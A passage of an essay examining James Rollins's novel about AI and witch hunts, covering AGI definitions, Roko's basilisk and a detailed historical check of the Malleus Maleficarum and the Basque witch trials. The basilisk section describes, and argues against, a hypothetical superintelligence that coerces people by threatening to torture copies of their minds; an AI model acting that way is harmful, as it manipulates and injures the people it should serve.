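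The definitions matter more as the dates get closer. Legg's threshold is the lowest, since a minimal AGI only has to match what people can typically do. Hassabis asks for much more, and has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Legg's prediction could therefore come true in 2027 before any AI met Hassabis's standard. Neither definition requires the self-awareness in Rollins's question. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, so people could still disagree about whether an AI had crossed Rollins's threshold even if it passed every test of ability.

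Two of the researchers told Rollins that AGI already existed. They said, "And here's the proof," and he found it convincing. He has not published the proof or named the researchers. On his website he refers to "a handful" of researchers instead of two, then immediately gives the example of AlphaGo, which could not hold a conversation. If the researchers' evidence was similar, they were defining AGI very broadly.

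Rollins's own timetable, in which an AGI becomes a superintelligence in weeks or less, also counts against them. An AGI that existed when he did his interviews in 2018 should have become a superintelligence before the novel was published, and DeepMind's founders would probably not still be predicting AGI eight years later.

### The curse

Rollins does not name the curse in his opening note or on his website. On the website, he adds that no witch cast it and that readers may be dooming themselves "for all eternity". The mention of eternity is another reason to think he means Roko's basilisk.

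The idea comes from a 2010 post by a user called Roko on LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a future superintelligence wants to have existed as early as possible. It cannot send a threat back in time, but people alive today can try to predict what it will do. If they conclude that it will punish everyone who knew about it and failed to help, some will help out of fear, so the AI gains from being the kind that punishes. It has no reason to punish people who never heard the argument, because the argument could not have frightened them.

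Most of its victims would be dead by then, so the eternal punishment depends on copying their minds. In a passage from Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, quoted in a blog post on TagTeam, the AI makes a perfect copy of the victim's mind and tortures it for billions of subjective years. The argument assumes that such a copy would be the same person as the victim, which gives the reader a reason to fear for herself.

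One objection to the argument is that punishment would come too late to gain the AI anything. A defender can answer that an AI known to skip the punishment would never have frightened anyone. But nobody in 2019 could know what an AI that did not exist yet would do. People imagine the threat themselves, and they can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes those who *did* help. Refusing to give in to such threats also removes the reason for making them.

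Yudkowsky banned discussion of the basilisk on the forum for several years, which did a lot to make it famous. The punishing AI that Roko described was benevolent. It aimed to exist sooner because people it could have saved would die every day it was delayed. This is awkward for Rollins, because Mara's puppy would not protect people from an AI that tortured some of them out of concern for everyone else.

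### What Rollins fears and hopes for

"Doing the research frightened me," Rollins told St. Louis Public Radio. Many of the researchers seemed frightened too, and he said that writing a novel was one way to work through such fears and look for a happy ending. He fears the transition, when a new superintelligence might see people as competitors for resources and kill or enslave them.

Rollins is hopeful about what comes afterwards. He told Brown that opinion on AI divides into two camps, "Singularitarians", who expect human-level AI to be a great benefit, and people like Musk and Hawking, who expect it to wipe out humanity. He places himself in the first camp, provided that we survive. He expects AI to explain the brain, solve our medical problems and speed up technology in general. He told New Books in Science Fiction that the two Eves stand for the risks and rewards of the singularity, the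 point at which machines surpass human intelligence. His division is too neat, because Hawking said he did not know which outcome to expect, and people in either camp could accept Rollins's own condition, "if we survive".

Rollins's complaint that only a small part of the industry works on friendly AI was fair. As late as 2022, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. But cautious people often worked for the same companies as those in a hurry. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a race that would leave no time for safety precautions, and it later became one of the fastest-moving companies in the industry.

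Rollins says in the opening note that nobody can stop superintelligence, but he seems to think a cautionary tale is still useful because people can influence which kind arrives. In the newsletter he calls the book a possible path to our salvation, and he told Brown he hoped it would draw readers into science and engineering, because the world needs more scientists "and fewer politicians". That preference follows from his belief that rules cannot work. If he is wrong about that, some politicians could give Mara more time.

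## The witch-hunt history and its comparison with AI

Rollins wanted to write about witch hunts long before he thought of including AI. He told Brown that he learned of the *Malleus Maleficarum* from a National Geographic television programme, couldn't see how to make a thriller out of it, and put it in the cardboard box where he keeps ideas. Then he read articles about women scientists who felt persecuted by male colleagues, and decided to pair them with the women whom witch hunters had killed. For the modern half of the story, he chose human-like AI because he needed a science so advanced that it looks miraculous. He told The Real Book Spy that many people consider such science modern "witchcraft".

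The link between witch hunts and AI comes from a line by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Rollins opens his scientific note with the line and dates it to a 1962 essay, though Clarke only added it when he revised the essay in 1973. On his website, Rollins gives the example of an iPhone taken back in time a few decades.

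His example of discrimination is the Canadian physicist Donna Strickland, who in 2018 became the third woman in 117 years to win the Nobel Prize in Physics. The count is correct, but Strickland is an awkward choice, because she told the BBC that colleagues had always treated her as an equal. A better example would have been Wikipedia, where a volunteer editor had rejected a draft article about her a few months before the prize because it didn't show that she was notable enough.

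### One book and sixty thousand deaths

In the historical note that opens the novel, Rollins says that the killing began rather suddenly in the fifteenth century, traces it to the publication of the *Malleus*, and says it killed more than 60,000 people in almost three centuries. The total is a little high. beSpacific's *How the Malleus maleficarum fueled the witch trial craze* gives 40,000 to 60,000 executions between 1400 and 1775, and EBSCO's *Malleus maleficarum* gives a maximum of 50,000 to 60,000. A common scholarly estimate is that about 45,000 of the 90,000 people prosecuted were executed. Around three-quarters of the dead were women.

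Rollins made a different and much weaker claim to Brown, that "the inquisition led to almost sixty thousand deaths." Ereticopedia's *Dizionario di eretici, dissidenti e inquisitori nel mondo mediterraneo* collects historians' estimates of executions under the Spanish Inquisition for all offences, which range from 2,750 to 12,100. Secular courts passed most of Europe's death sentences for witchcraft, although too many records are missing to calculate the exact share. About half of the executions for witchcraft took place in the German lands, where hundreds of small courts worked with little supervision.

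The dates also make it hard to blame the witch hunt on one book. In *The Hammer of Witches*, his translation of the *Malleus*, Christopher Mackay uses the printer's business records to show that copies were probably on sale by December 1486. The worst persecution ran from about 1560 to 1630, some three generations later. Printers brought out about fourteen editions by 1520, then none until 1574, when the trials were already multiplying. Before Kramer, four works from around the 1430s had described the new kind of witch, who made a pact with the Devil, flew to meetings with him and killed babies. Kramer put the theology and the courtroom procedure into one volume. UMass Boston's *Witchcraft and the Occult, 1400-1700* calls the book important but rejects the claim that it was responsible for the witch hunt.

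In 2024 the social scientists Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao tried to measure how much printing affected when cities held their first witch trial. They studied 553 cities in Central Europe, about a quarter of which ever held one. When the number of editions of the *Malleus* printed in the previous ten years rose from about one to nearly three, the odds of a first trial in a given year rose by 30%. For a city with a 1 in 1,000 chance that year, the chance would rise to 1.3 in 1,000.

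That effect is modest and may be partly an illusion. The count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so anything else changing across the region at the time could produce the same pattern. Cities close to a press that printed the book were no more likely to start trials than distant ones. The researchers reasonably reply that copies were carried far from where they were printed.

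The example of other cities seems to have mattered more. Cities were more likely to begin witch trials when places nearby had recently held them, and much more likely when they traded with other well-connected cities. Free and imperial cities, which largely governed themselves, had nearly six times the odds of starting trials that other cities had, while members of the Hanseatic League, a group of trading towns, had less than a fifth of the odds. Bad weather made no difference. The data leave out villages, where many of the trials happened, but they are consistent with persecution spreading as magistrates read about witches and then saw their neighbours hold trials.

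### The pope and the professors

Rollins says that Pope Innocent VIII and the University of Cologne gave the *Malleus* their blessing, but the pope's letter dates from 1484, two years before the book existed. Kramer had met resistance as an inquisitor in Germany and asked the pope to confirm his powers. Mackay explains that papal clerks copied the background section of such letters more or less word for word from the petition. So Innocent backed Kramer's authority to prosecute witches, partly in Kramer's own words, and Kramer later printed the letter with his book.

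Historians still disagree about whether the Cologne theology faculty approved the *Malleus Maleficarum*. The book contains a certificate, dated 19 May 1487, in which members of the faculty approve it. UMass Boston calls the certificate partly forged. The case for forgery rests on a later report that two of the professors denied taking part, and on the notary's own admission that he left during the proceedings. Mackay finds the forgery claim absurd because the certificate names Jacob Sprenger, a well-known Cologne professor, as co-author of the book, and only a fool would have forged a sworn document that Sprenger was bound to see. That is a good argument, but in October of the same year Sprenger obtained permission to take action against Kramer, which would be strange if they were co-authors. Rollins could fairly have written that the faculty's approval is disputed.

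Kramer needed the endorsements because his 1485 prosecution of eight women for sorcery in Innsbruck had failed. The local bishop took over the case, let it lapse and told him to leave the diocese. Kramer claimed in the *Malleus* to have had 48 women condemned, and later raised the figure to 200, but Mackay finds little evidence for most of them.

### The inquisitor in the prologue

Alonso de Salazar Frías, the doubting inquisitor in the prologue, was a real person. Rollins keeps his doubts but changes most of what happened to him.

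Historian Lu Ann Homza's *Village Infernos and Witches' Advocates* (2022) starts the story in December 1608, when a young woman named María de Ximildegui came home to Zugarramurdi from France, said she had belonged to a coven there, and began naming neighbours. Within four weeks, at least ten people had confessed in the parish church and asked the village's pardon. The Inquisition's tribunal in Logroño then took up the case, and in November 1610 it sentenced 31 people for witchcraft, eleven of them to the stake. The executioners burned six alive and burned effigies of the other five, who had already died in prison. In the novel's prologue, the number burned is twelve, and the trial took place two years before June 1611, when the actual gap was seven months.

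Accusations went on spreading, and in May 1611 the Inquisition's council in Madrid had an inquisitor sent back to the villages. The job fell to Salazar, the junior of the tribunal's three inquisitors, because the other two had already done their tours. He returned in January 1612 having dealt with 1,802 cases:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Children absolved as a precaution (girls under 12, boys under 14) | 1,384 |
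| Reconciled with the Church after confessing to witchcraft | 290 |
| Withdrew earlier confessions | 81 |
| Absolved of a light suspicion of heresy | 41 |
| Said they had relapsed into witchcraft | 6 |

Rollins sets his prologue on 23 June 1611, a month into this journey, when the Crucibulum burns six women and a Jesuit priest at Zugarramurdi. There is no known record of such an event. According to Argia's *08 November 1610*, the Inquisition's last documented executions in the Basque Country were in 1610. The real Salazar was carrying an offer of pardon for witches who confessed, as he does in the novel. The violence he heard about came mostly from neighbours. Parents believed that witches were taking their children to the Devil at night, and villagers, encouraged by the Inquisition's local employees, beat and tortured suspects. Some children made accusations in return for a gift as small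 as a chestnut.

In March 1612 Salazar reported that the tribunal did not have enough proof to try anyone. The stories contradicted each other, there was almost no physical evidence, and bribery and torture had produced many of the confessions. His two colleagues were furious and fought him for a year and a half. In 1614 the council called him to Madrid, where he helped write new rules that required inquisitors to separate real events from illusions, consider other explanations for disasters, discourage forced confessions and let people take confessions back. The council also lifted the sentences of 1610, including those of people who had died.

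Rollins says on his website that Salazar's arguments made the Spanish Inquisition one of the first organisations in Europe to outlaw the burning of witches. The Inquisition's rules did not ban this, but they required so much proof that the effect was nearly the same, and most historians have thought that the Inquisition hardly ever prosecuted witches again. Secular courts did not have to follow the rules, and a few years later courts in Catalonia hanged dozens of people for witchcraft.

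Homza also portrays Salazar as less of a lone hero. Salazar never denied that witchcraft was possible in theory. The bishop of Pamplona and the royal court in Navarre prosecuted people who had tormented suspects, and some suspects, most of them illiterate, sued their accusers and won.

### A patron saint and a secret sect

Saint Columba, whose heir the dying priest foretells, has some basis in Galician tradition. Ancient Origins' *Saint, Witch or Both* quotes the historian Allyson Poska, who writes that people across Galicia know Saint Comba, the local form of the name, as the patron saint of witches. They ask her both to intercede for witches and to protect people from them. In the legend she is a witch who meets Christ on the road, much as Rollins tells it.

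Rollins's statement that Columba was an actual ninth-century witch has far less support. Catholic Answers' *Columba, Saint* lists two virgin martyrs named Columba. One was beheaded near Sens in France in the third century. The other was a nun whom the Muslim rulers of Córdoba put to death in 853, and Rollins probably took his date from her. The witch comes from folklore, and Poska's evidence includes a remark that a modern Galician made to a folklorist. The tradition is still alive, but it does not show that there was a medieval cult of healers for inquisitors to hunt.

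The Crucibulum has no known historical basis. In his newsletter, Rollins describes it as an inner cabal of the Inquisition that went on burning witches while others were losing interest, and adds that "many" believe it still exists in dark corners of Spain. He names none of these people and gives no source. The newsletter advertises the novel, so he may have been continuing its fiction. Salazar and his colleagues spent eighteen months denouncing each other to Madrid in letters that survive, and one of them would surely have mentioned a faction that was burning villagers without trial.

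### Eve as a witch

Rollins describes the women who died in the witch hunts as healers, or as educated women who dared to question nature, and calls them early scientists. In his comparison, Mara is the healer and the men who murder her sponsors are the inquisitors. Some healers were in fact tried. Kramer gives judges a procedure for people who had only broken spells by forbidden means, which was ordinary work for a village healer. But in Navarre, Homza found accusations against men, teenage girls, new mothers and the rich, and Kramer's own charges are mostly about hailstorms, sex with demons, dead infants and missing penises. Kramer devotes a chapter to why women take to sorcery more than men do, which supports Rollins's claim that the hunters hated women, but the evidence that they hated these women for their learning is much weaker.

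The fear of knowledge works better inside the novel. The priest gives Salazar a relic that looks like a saint's finger until Salazar turns it over and sees wires and metal bones. It reminds him of a clockwork monk that an inventor had built for the emperor Charles V. A monk of that kind survives in the Smithsonian. The scene illustrates Clarke's remark and prepares the reader for the leader of the killers in Coimbra, who sees a computer program as witchcraft.

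The comparison fits poorly because Clarke was talking about machines that work. The women accused of witchcraft could not raise storms, so every charge of harmful magic was false, but Eve can help destroy a city. The sect's leader is wrong about where Eve comes from, and murder would be wrong in any case, but he is right that Eve is dangerous, and Rollins gives the same warning in his own notes. Taken to its conclusion, the comparison would make witch hunters of Hawking, many of the researchers who frightened Rollins, and Rollins himself. It also fits poorly on gender, since most people who build AI are men and those who worry about it are not particularly hostile to women.

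Rollins could reply that he condemns the sect's actions, not its fear. Mara also fears what Eve might become. That is a fair reading, but it means the comparison with witch hunts does little to show whether the fear is justified. Salazar's questions are more useful for that. He asked what proof of witchcraft there was, who had produced it and how, and the answers were damning for the case that witchcraft had occurred. The same questions about AI can get a different answer, because people can test what a program does.

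A philosopher writing for Religion News Service instead compares the printing press, which spread false stories about witches, with the internet, which spreads false stories now. In this comparison, the persecutors are the ones using the new technology. The Crucibulum, with its stolen copy of Eve, fits this comparison well, since Kramer also used the most advanced technology of his time, the 1480s, to defend the faith against an imaginary conspiracy.
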